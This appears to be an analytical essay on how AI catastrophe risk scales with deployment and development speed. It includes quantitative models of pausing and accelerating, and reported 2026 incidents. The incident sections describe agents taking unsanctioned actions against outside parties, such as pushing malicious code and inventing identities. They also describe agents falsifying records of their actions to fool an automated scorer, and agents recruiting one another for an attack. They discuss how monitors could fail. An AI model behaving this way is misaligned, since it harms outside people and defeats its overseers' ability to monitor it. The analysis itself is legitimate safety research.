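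The risk depends on whether failures come in groups. Suppose the 30,000 agents in the first example still average 0.3 failures a day, but fail only in groups of 700. A group would fail about once in six years, and the chance of any failure on a given day would drop from 26 percent to 0.04 percent. Harm that one agent can do alone would happen on far fewer days, but harm that takes hundreds of agents would become much more likely. The chance of 700 failures in one day would be about 14 percent in any year, while with independent failures it would practically never happen. The company might also see several years without a failure and conclude that its agents were safe.

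A group of agents may also do things that none of them could do alone. METR thinks the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Tests of one agent at a time would miss this danger. It could also grow faster than the number of agents, since doubling the agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might find each other. METR is less sure how much the cooperation helped overall. The agents sometimes got into conflicts, and in the days METR examined they never found a general way to cheat the scorer.

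One advantage of a shared cause is that a developer may be able to correct it in every copy at once. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the behaviour came from particular training runs. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover that question.

### What 10 bad runs out of 122 can show

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Incident Report* (2026), which covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, or 8.2 percent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during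 testing* (2026) reported on August 4 that AISI and a second testing organization had both found new cases of models trying to get into outside systems.

If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions would probably lie between about 4 and 15 percent, but they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

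The overall rate also mixes very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had given more of the runs to Mythos 5, the overall rate would probably have been higher, without any change in the models. The 44 clean runs in the last row rule out only rates above about 7 percent, so the zero there isn't strong evidence of safety.

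Multiplying 8.2 percent by the number of agents in ordinary use would be a mistake, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open access to the internet. The task was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

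Applying the test result to ordinary use requires knowing how often agents meet a comparable situation and how often the safeguards fail when they do. Suppose every task were as provocative as AISI's and the filters stopped 999 out of 1,000 attempts. About one task in 12,000 would then end in unsanctioned action, or about 25 a day among the 30,000 agents. The true figure should be far lower, since most work gives an agent no reason to attack anyone. But the filters might stop a smaller share of attempts than average when facing the most persistent agents, which would try more ways around them.

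AISI's rate is also hard to compare with Anthropic's one blocked decision in 47,000, because an AISI run contains many decisions. If a run had 1,000 decisions, for example, Anthropic's rate would mean a blocked decision in about 2 percent of runs. AISI's result does show that models can behave this way without instructions to deceive anyone, and that models from two developers have done so.

### Does wider use make failures easier to catch?

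A good reply to the worry about the number of deployed systems is that most failures are small and people can repair the damage. Wider use also reveals rare failures sooner, so developers can correct them, and gives defenders better tools.

The argument about detection is the strongest. A company whose agents do 300,000 tasks a day will meet a one-in-a-million failure about every three days. A company whose agents do 300 tasks a day would wait nine years on average. If reviewers notice each failure with probability d, and the developer then fixes the flaw immediately, the expected number of failures up to the fix is

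1/d

however many agents are running. With an even chance of noticing each failure, that is two failures, whether the company has 30,000 agents or a million. More agents produce them sooner but don't produce more of them.

This result holds only if the fault is fixed quickly. If the fix takes ten days, the 30,000 agents fail three more times, while a million agents fail 100 more times. The result also depends on reviewers keeping up with the agents. Anthropic's second monitoring system, which examines work after the fact, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most important to people. If the company ran ten times as many agents with the same reviewers, people would see one flagged transcript in 20,000 instead of one in 2,000. The Next Web reported that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

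The two incidents support both sides. At AISI, the security team contained the agents within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Yet AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. In the OpenAI incident, METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. These were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, but the technique had spread from agent to agent. A monitor that relied on such records could therefore fail for many copies at once.

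There is less evidence that wide use helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its defence against OpenAI's agents, according to a headline carried in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. But it was using the model to deal with damage that other AI models had caused. AI tools also helped to find many of the software flaws that companies disclosed in June, as described earlier, and the benefits of fixing them can build up over time.

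The relevant measure for recoverable harms, such as faulty code, mistaken purchases or small frauds, is their expected number, which grows in proportion to use unless developers correct the causes. The benefits also grow with use, so a company can reasonably accept more small failures in exchange for more useful work.

For other harms, the first failure causes most of the damage. Once someone has stolen a dangerous model or obtained workable instructions for a weapon, they can make copies, so a second theft or leak adds much less harm. Detecting the first one afterwards also helps little. More use raises the chance of that first failure until it is almost certain, after which further use adds little risk.

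The 30,000 agents in the example do about 110 million tasks a year. Keeping the chance of even one irreversible failure below 1 percent a year would require a failure rate below about one in 11 billion tasks, assuming failures are independent. At the same pace, confirming that rate from the record alone would take about 300 years without a failure. A million agents would need a rate 33 times lower.

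## What does the earlier arrival of transformative AI do to total risk?

Developers can also use safety improvements to speed up the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. An earlier arrival means the world spends fewer years exposed to whatever dangers exist beforehand, which lowers total risk. But it also leaves people less time to prepare, which raises the risk of the arrival itself.

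Suppose the world runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in every year before transformative AI arrives. The arrival carries a single step risk, and if it goes well, the yearly risk ends. (All these figures are invented.) If AI arrives in 20 years, and long preparation has brought the arrival risk down to 10 percent, then

total risk = 1 − 0.99^20 × 0.9 = 26.4 percent

If it arrives in ten years, with the preparation half finished and an arrival risk of 20 percent, then

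total risk = 1 − 0.99^10 × 0.8 = 27.6 percent

The early date is slightly worse, even though it avoids ten years of exposure. The two dates would be equally dangerous if the early arrival carried a risk of 18.6 percent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the extra ten years cut the arrival risk by at least 8.6 percentage points, from 18.6 to 10 percent.

Now suppose the developer has a fixed tolerance and launches as soon as the arrival risk is down to 10 percent. A safety breakthrough then halves the arrival risk at every date, so that it reaches 10 percent in year 10 instead of year 20. The developer launches ten years sooner:

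| | Total at 1% yearly risk | Total at 0.1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough: 20 years, 10% arrival risk | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| Breakthrough, same date: 20 years, 5% arrival risk | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Breakthrough, earlier date: 10 years, 10% arrival risk | 18.6% | 10.9% |

At a yearly risk of 1 percent, using the breakthrough to launch sooner gives the lowest total risk, because ten more years of exposure would add more risk than the last five percentage points of arrival risk that waiting would remove. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the earlier launch cancels about 82 percent of the safety gain. The result depends on how much danger the arrival of advanced AI would end.

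Some of the yearly risk may also come from AI development itself. Spreading a fixed number of releases over more years does not increase that part of the risk, as explained earlier, and it gives more time to prepare.

### When is another month worth the wait?

Let q be the arrival risk if transformative AI came today. As a hazard, this is A = −ln(1 − q), which can be added to H, the cumulative hazard of the years before arrival. The chance of getting through both is e^(−H − A). Another month of waiting increases H by the hazard of that month, while the month's preparation reduces A. The delay therefore lowers total risk if

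fall in A during the month > hazard of waiting that month

With a yearly risk of 1 percent, a month of waiting adds a hazard of about 0.0008. If q is 20 percent, the month's preparation has to lower q by only about 0.07 percentage points to offset this. The racing companies in Gan's model, described earlier, accept a month's delay only if it removes about a hundred times as much hazard as it adds, so they would pass up many delays that would make everyone safer.

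Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, derives the same condition for the launch of a superintelligent system. The best moment comes when the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch equals the background rate of extinction. If preparation cuts the arrival risk by a constant 10 percent a year, each year of waiting removes less hazard than the last:

| Arrival risk now | A year later | Hazard removed | Hazard of waiting, at 1% a year |
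|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| 20% | 18% | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile at an arrival risk of about 9 percent. In general the limit is

q = h/(h + r)

where h is the yearly hazard of waiting and r the rate at which the arrival risk falls. Binder's own illustration has a background risk of only 0.1 percent a year, which puts the limit at about 1 percent.

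A government or company may care more about its own survival than about humanity's, and its own is usually less secure. A government that saw a 1 percent chance each year of its own destruction would launch AI once the risk from launching fell to 9 percent, when humanity would do better to wait for 1 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk by making the launch attractive to such a government too early. But a government acting alone would have launched anyway once the risk had fallen to 9 percent, so the conclusion also requires that the technique let the government launch before a more careful developer who would have waited for a lower risk.

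The monthly test can also mislead when preparation lowers risk all at once instead of gradually. Suppose the arrival risk stays at 20 percent for two years while a legislature sets up an inspection agency, then drops to 15 percent when the agency opens. For most of those two years, no single month of waiting appears to help. But at a yearly risk of 1 percent, waiting the full two years lowers total risk from 20 percent to 16.7 percent. Decision-makers should therefore consider the effect of longer delays as well as single months.

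### What makes preparation productive?

How much a delay improves safety depends on what limits preparation. Some preparation takes calendar time. Courts and legislatures work slowly however many people they employ, and extra researchers can't shorten a five-year study of how people come to depend on AI. Other preparation takes research effort, which a developer can pay for. If twice as many researchers could do 20 years' work in ten, the early arrival in the first example would carry a risk of only 10 percent, and the early date would be clearly safer. A third kind requires access to capable models, either to study or to help with the work. It depends on how long researchers have with models close to the dangerous ones, so a delay before those models exist achieves little.

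McAleese estimated in 2022 how quickly research would lower the arrival risk. Progress slows as researchers solve the easiest problems, but more people join the field. Their work also becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because they can be more confident that they are working on the right kind of system. He guessed that these effects combine into a roughly straight line, with each year of research removing one percentage point from an arrival risk of about 50 percent. That is far more than the 0.003 points a year he estimates for the state risks from nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters. But he calls the estimate very uncertain, and a straight line assumes that every year of delay lowers the risk equally. If the growing relevance of the research matters most, a year of delay near the end lowers the risk far more than one at the start.

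Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, centres his case for slowing down on timing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. He calls today's models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on more reliable operations, aligning models with human values, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing.

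By the condition for delay, Amodei's argument doesn't need a large reduction in arrival risk. If the arrival risk is 20 percent and the waiting risk is 1 percent a year, the extra year lowers total risk as long as it cuts the arrival risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The argument is weaker on the risk of waiting. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the entire internet. Slowing down would postpone that danger too if everyone did it, but the danger may still arrive during the wait if only the careful companies slow down.

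The incidents of 2026 support his claim that capable models are worth studying. METR examined how hundreds of agents recruited each other for an attack, which nobody could have studied in the models of 2023 because they weren't able to do it. But the attack had to happen before METR could study it, so learning from more capable models has its own risks.

The evidence that AI can do much of the safety work is weaker. AI tools helped find many of the software flaws that companies disclosed in June, but a programmer can check whether a reported flaw is real much more easily than anyone can check a claim that the next model won't deceive its developers. METR also found agents falsifying records of their own actions, and human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. AI will probably speed up work whose results people can verify quickly, and help less with judging whether a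 more capable system is safe.

AI assistance also speeds up capability research. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. If AI doubles the pace of both safety and capability research, researchers do the same amount of safety work before transformative AI arrives, but in half the calendar time, so laws, institutions and slow experiments fall behind.

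Other critics doubt that a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the research. He calls the companies' plans for using AI in this way nebulous. He thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, because America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown required. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

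*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. It argues that the risks depend heavily on how developers build AI and can be made very small with the right choices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Thezvi) accepts that careless developers can make the danger much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but disputes that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. If Thezvi is right, the first year or two of delay could still be worthwhile, but the arrival risk afterward would remain high.

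A pause can also gain much less time than its length suggests. Lifland reports estimates from the group's model of AI progress for three measures. They are medians from wide ranges:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Wait 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
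| Wait 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Postpone one large training run by 6 weeks while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |

The six-week postponement gains so little because researchers keep making progress in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the resulting delay. Even the longest waiting period in the table gains less than half of Amodei's extra year.

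### Bostrom's answer for people now alive

Bostrom asks how long to wait before launching superintelligence, and his answers are often surprisingly short. He uses the life expectancies given earlier: 40 more years without superintelligence, which implies that 2.5 percent of people now alive die each year, and 1,400 after a successful launch, which is what the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds would give. A failed launch kills everyone. The chance of failure starts at p₀ and falls by a constant proportion each year as safety research advances. The launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

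t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the death rate after it (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk of failure falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today. The table gives the best delay for a range of cases:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
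| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 9.5 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

At a starting risk of 50 percent, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour a short delay. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, a year's wait removes half a percentage point of risk while 2.5 percent of people die of ordinary causes. If it falls by 99 percent a year, almost all the risk is gone after the first year, so waiting longer gains little. Long delays make sense at rates in between, when each year removes enough risk to justify the wait but the safety work takes many years.

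Rearranging the formula gives the risk at which it becomes best to launch:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The risk that remains at launch is about 19 percent if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and 3.4 percent if it falls by 50 percent a year. The starting risk doesn't affect these figures, provided that waiting is worthwhile at all. A breakthrough that halves the risk at every date therefore leaves the risk at launch unchanged and only makes the launch earlier, by up to 6.6 years at 10 percent progress a year. A lasting increase in the rate of safety progress does lower the risk at launch.

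### Life expectancy or total risk?

The launch limit in Bostrom's model closely resembles Binder's h/(h + r), but with ordinary deaths in place of extinction. Because ordinary deaths are so common, this makes an enormous difference to the answer. Take a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, and a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year:

| Aim | Best delay | Launch risk | Total extinction risk |
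|---|---|---|---|
| Longest life expectancy for people now alive | 8 months | 19% | 19% |
| Lowest total risk | 29 years | 0.9% | 3.8% |

Waiting 29 years would cut the total extinction risk by four fifths, but about half of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes before the launch. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore has good reason to hurry, but counting future generations as well gives a strong reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits.

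Bostrom originally planned to analyze the timing that minimizes existential risk as well, but left it out to keep the paper from growing further, and he warns that other factors would matter to an overall judgment. In a 2003 paper, he showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be best when they lower existential risk. His results for people now alive therefore can't show that an early launch lowers total risk.

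The measure is also questionable for people now alive, because it averages over them. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also mean the expected share of people killed. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give each survivor 1,400 years would count as a small improvement, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years. Many people would reject such a launch even if they would accept some risk to their own lives.

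More realistic preferences change the delays, but the pattern remains. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent progress a year, the best delay in the basic model is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, but falls to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4. Old, sick and poor people generally gain from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

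In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58, so effective treatments for ageing might matter to him soon, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. His objection shows that people who are supposed to benefit from an early launch may still not want to take the risk.

### Go fast, then pause?

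Bostrom does not recommend moving quickly all the way to the launch. In a second model, he separates the time until developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level abilities, from a deliberate pause after that point. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, and to slow down again when they have solved the easier problems. One version of the model has four stages:

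| Time since AGI became available | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| Next year | 25% | 52% |
| Next five years | 5% | 40% |
| After that | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

Nearly half of the risk disappears in the first 16 months. If AGI were available today, the best pause would be 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or more. Each of these pauses ends at the boundary between two stages, where safety progress abruptly slows. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then deploy it slowly.

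If developers could also choose when AGI becomes available, the best plan would often be to hurry and then pause before launch. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years to arrive, and the launch risk would start at 20 percent and fall by 5 percent of its current level each year until then. In Bostrom's model, the best plan would be to go straight to AGI and pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years before AGI would normally arrive. The launch risk would be about 10.5 percent, compared with about 6.3 percent if developers took the normal ten years and then paused for the same time.

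Hurrying through those ten years lowers total risk only if the other dangers it avoids exceed about 0.46 percent a year, nearly five times Binder's background rate. The case for the pause is much stronger, because its first 3.6 months alone remove 30 percent of the remaining risk.

The advice depends on these assumed rates of safety progress. If safety mainly needs laws and institutions, rushing to AGI uses up the calendar time they require, and a short pause can't make up for it. A rush followed by a pause also requires the developer to actually pause when the time comes. Bostrom suggests that the leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that lead at a few months. By Epoch AI's index, the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, so a company acting alone might not complete even the first of his four stages.

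Better information can also lead to an earlier launch. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, decision-makers launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. In one scenario, the tests bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average launch risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People now alive still gain in expected value, because they wait less for systems that seem safe. But total extinction risk may rise, because part of the benefit of even a good safety test can go toward launching sooner instead of reducing risk.

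A lower death rate would make people more willing to wait. If medicine reduced ordinary annual mortality to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 percent would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, again assuming AGI were available today. Research on ageing could therefore lower AI risk indirectly, because fewer people now alive would die during a delay.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early could use up public support before a pause would be most useful. Development could continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, or an exemption for national security could push it into the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies stopped training new models, progress could jump when the pause ended, leaving people no chance to adapt to the systems in between. In that last case, transformative AI would arrive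 later but still carry a higher risk than it would have without the pause.

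## Can a faster passage through a dangerous period lower total risk?

A world on its way to safer technology spends less time in danger if it gets there sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have turned this thought into the most careful argument for speed. In the simplest version of their model, the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced the world's technology is. Technology passes through each level once, so the cumulative hazard is a sum over levels:

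H = sum of (yearly hazard at each level × years spent there)

At twice the speed, the world spends half as long at every level, and H falls by half.

Suppose that technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year for the next 30 years. Then comes a dangerous stage of 20 years at 1 percent a year, and after that the hazard is practically zero. (These are invented figures.)

| | Normal speed | Double speed |
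|---|---|---|
| Hazard from the early stage | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Hazard from the dangerous stage | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total risk | 20.5% | 10.9% |
| Risk within the first 25 years | 2.5% | 10.9% |

Doubling the speed nearly halves the total risk, but it more than quadruples the risk over the first 25 years because the dangerous stage begins after 15 years instead of 30. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that someone who cares mainly about those 25 years has good reason to slow technology down. Their case for speed concerns humanity's long-run survival.

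The progress also has to last. If the world jumps ahead for a year and then falls back to its old path, it hasn't skipped any of the danger, and it may have added a year at a higher hazard.

### Standing still

In the same model, a permanent stop is eventually fatal because a constant hazard adds up without limit. If technology stays forever at a level with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century, a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years.

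Going back to safer technology doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might fall at first, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the past century's dangers again. With enough repeats, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. Natural dangers such as asteroids are tiny by comparison, and their paper cites an estimate of less than 1 in 870,000 a year.

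*The Risks of Stagnation*, a Works in Progress article for general readers, argues that if we already have the means to destroy ourselves and don't yet care enough about safety, stagnation leaves us stuck at a high level of risk.

This argument applies to stopping forever and has little bearing on a temporary pause. A ten-year pause at a risk of 0.1 percent a year adds about one percentage point of risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, overlooks this difference when it concludes from the paper that slowing technological progress usually makes civilization more likely to fail. The more careful *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that halting technology has its own dangers, but treats the choice as a comparison of two risks, either of which could be larger.

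### When progress itself is dangerous

So far all the danger has been state risk. If there is also step risk, moving faster packs more of the dangerous steps into each year. Let the hazard rate rise with the speed of progress to the power ζ (the Greek letter zeta). Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years, so the total hazard over the same stretch of technology changes by a factor of

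2^ζ / 2 = 2^(ζ − 1)

| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Total hazard at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Half |
| 1 | Double | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times | Double |

At ζ = 0 the formula gives the pure state risk of the first example. At ζ = 1 each step carries the same risk at any pace. The economist Charles Jones assumed this in 2016 in what he called a "Russian roulette" model of technology, and again in a 2024 paper on AI. In his models, risk depends on the number of advances and not the time between them, so the choice that matters is when to stop. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer, the best plan is to develop technology up to some level and then stop permanently. This doesn't contradict the case against stagnation, because in Jones's models a world that has stopped developing technology faces no risk.

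A developer can fix its risk tolerance per release, which corresponds to ζ = 1, or per month, which corresponds to ζ = 0. If it accepts the same risk for every release and needs a fixed number of releases to reach its goal, the total risk doesn't depend on its pace. If it accepts the same risk every month, the total depends only on the number of months, so finishing sooner would lower it, though the monthly cap may be what stops the developer from going faster.

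Real progress probably carries both state and step risk. Suppose the world needs 20 more steps to reach safety and normally takes one a year. Each year carries a state hazard of 0.4 percent, and each step at normal speed adds 0.1 percent. Let ζ = 2 for the step risk, so that doubling the speed doubles the hazard of each step. At v times the normal speed,

H = 20 × (0.4/v + 0.1v) percent

| Speed | Hazard per step | Total risk |
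|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.85% | 15.6% |
| Normal | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Double | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| Four times | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Eight times | 0.85% | 15.6% |

The safest pace here is twice the normal one, because the square root of the ratio between the two hazards is √(0.4/0.1) = 2. If the state hazard were only 0.01 percent a year, the safest pace would be about a third of normal.

In its December 2024 version, *Existential Risk and Growth* called the conflict between growth and survival typically illusory. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more precise. They write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that below this rate faster growth improves both consumption and safety. They thus allow that growth can be too fast. In a passage that 2PM quotes from the paper, the safest rate is above zero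 as long as there is any state risk. But it can still be well below today's rate, as the example shows, and nobody knows the hazards we would need to know to determine whether AI development is faster or slower than the safest rate.

Nobody has measured ζ for AI either. It should be above 1 if developers run several risky projects at once and the same few people must watch them all, or if a new model arrives before anyone has found the last one's flaws. It could be below 1 if one precaution covers many projects. Gan's assumption that step hazard follows the capability gained amounts to ζ = 1 for that part of the danger. This assumption simplifies the model but leaves out the main reason to fear speed.

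*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes 18 interviews in which participants, mostly from universities and frontier labs, described the automation of AI research as amplifying all other AI risks. One said that it "just speeds up other threat models." But if every danger and every protection arrived twice as soon, total risk would be lower or unchanged for any ζ up to 1. The claim that automation amplifies risk therefore also depends on protection falling behind, which is plausible but hard to establish from interviews.

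### Do richer societies buy enough safety?

The argument for speed depends on reaching a time when the hazard is close to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect such a time. In their model, the ideal planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety as society gets richer. A poor society may accept, for the sake of growth, a dangerous technology that a rich one would ban or pay to make safe. Risk then rises at first and later falls, as pollution often has, in a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner first proposed such a curve for existential risk in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, posted online under the name leopold (2019).

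In the model, society can consume an amount A, which grows with technology, but may keep only a share x of it and give up the rest for safety. Giving up consumption can mean paying for protection or doing without something dangerous. The yearly hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β

In the main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles A and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they consume no more than before, x falls to one half, and the hazard becomes 2 × 1/4, or half of what it was. If they consume 41 percent more than before, the hazard stays the same.

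This choice exists only if β is larger than α. Otherwise, even a society that spent all its new wealth on safety couldn't reduce the hazard, and it could survive only if consumption fell to zero.

An ideal planner's choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The model expresses this with a number γ (gamma), where doubling consumption divides the value of another dollar by 2^γ. Survival is possible in the long run only if γ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for its sum over time to stay finite. The illustration uses 1.5, which the paper describes as a central estimate from the economic literature. With this value, each doubling of A in the long run goes with about 32 percent more consumption and 13 percent less hazard.

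At 2 percent annual growth, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year. Because this decline is so gradual, growth that is too slow doesn't bring safety. With these figures, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time to avoid catastrophe, so adding the same amount every year would not be enough.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their illustration in 1949 and set today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year. The hazard keeps rising for about another 25 years before the planner begins to give up consumption. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent, and a sudden leap that skipped ten years of progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

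The gain is small because the leap removes only the hazard of the skipped years, which totals about 0.011. If the leap also added more than 0.011 to the hazard from the arrival of advanced AI, it would raise total risk. The safe future it brings closer is worth a lot, but most of the chance of reaching that future existed without the leap.

Faster growth can also help before it makes anyone richer, because people who expect a better future have more to lose and may take more care now. This extra care can even change the result for step risk. When ζ = 2, doubling the speed would normally double the total hazard over a stretch of technology. But with β = 2, γ = 1.5 and the same risk growth from one technology level to the next as in the main illustration, a planner already giving up consumption for safety would tighten protection enough to cut the hazard by about a third during a brief acceleration.

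That figure relies on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which helps equally whether one laboratory is doing risky experiments or ten are. Protective equipment is different, because every laboratory needs its own. AI safety involves both kinds of measure. A published method for detecting deception could protect every company's models, but somebody still has to test each model and watch each group of agents. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this part of their work is in no sense a thorough study.

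Actual policy also differs from the ideal planner's. The paper cites an estimate by the researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion well over a decade would cut the 1.85 percent chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would remove about a twentieth of the risk for less than a thousandth of the world's consumption. If governments could buy this reduction and haven't, they aren't limited by a lack of wealth. Shulman and Thornley conclude that policy is far from optimal even for people who care little about the distant future. Their figures rest on educated guesses, but policy would still fall short if those guesses were wrong by a large factor.

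Rivalry can keep that gap open as societies get richer, because each country or company bears the burden of its own caution, while everyone benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accepts that a society aware of its growing risk would spend more on safety, unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it. It also describes a danger specific to AI. If advanced systems run the economy and their values become fixed before anyone understands that consumption raises existential risk, the systems may underestimate that risk and never adopt the protection that a wiser planner would.

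In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They don't offer this result as an argument against regulation, and the case for speed is much weaker if strict regulation doesn't follow.

### When protection keeps to the calendar

If protection improves with time and not with technology, speed can be disastrous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct an example themselves. Technology after t years stands at (1 + t)^k, where a larger k means faster progress. The danger grows in proportion to technology, but protection divides it by (1 + t)², whatever the technology does. The yearly hazard is therefore

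(1 + t)^k / (1 + t)² = (1 + t)^(k − 2)

As long as k is below 1, the sum of this hazard over all future time is 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.5 it is 2. At k = 1.5 the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the sum has no limit:

| | Slow progress, k = 0.5 | Fast progress, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard after 3 years | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cumulative hazard after 99 years | 1.8 | 18 |
| Cumulative hazard over all time | 2.0 | No limit |
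| Chance of surviving forever | 13.5% | 0 |

Within three years, the fast world has taken on as much hazard as the slow world ever will. (The hazards are enormous because the example serves to show what is possible, not what is likely.)

The slow world reaches technology level 8 after 63 years, and the fast world reaches it after 3. At that point the fast world is advancing 48 times as quickly, which on its own would cut its hazard per unit of progress to 1/48 of the slow world's. But it has had so little time to build protection that its yearly hazard is 256 times as high, so its hazard per unit of progress is more than five times the slow world's.

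The argument for speed is sound only to the extent that protection comes with the technology rather than taking years to build. Courts, treaties and long studies take years. Safety research that uses AI is closer to coming with the technology, since better models may speed it up.

### Speeding up AI alone

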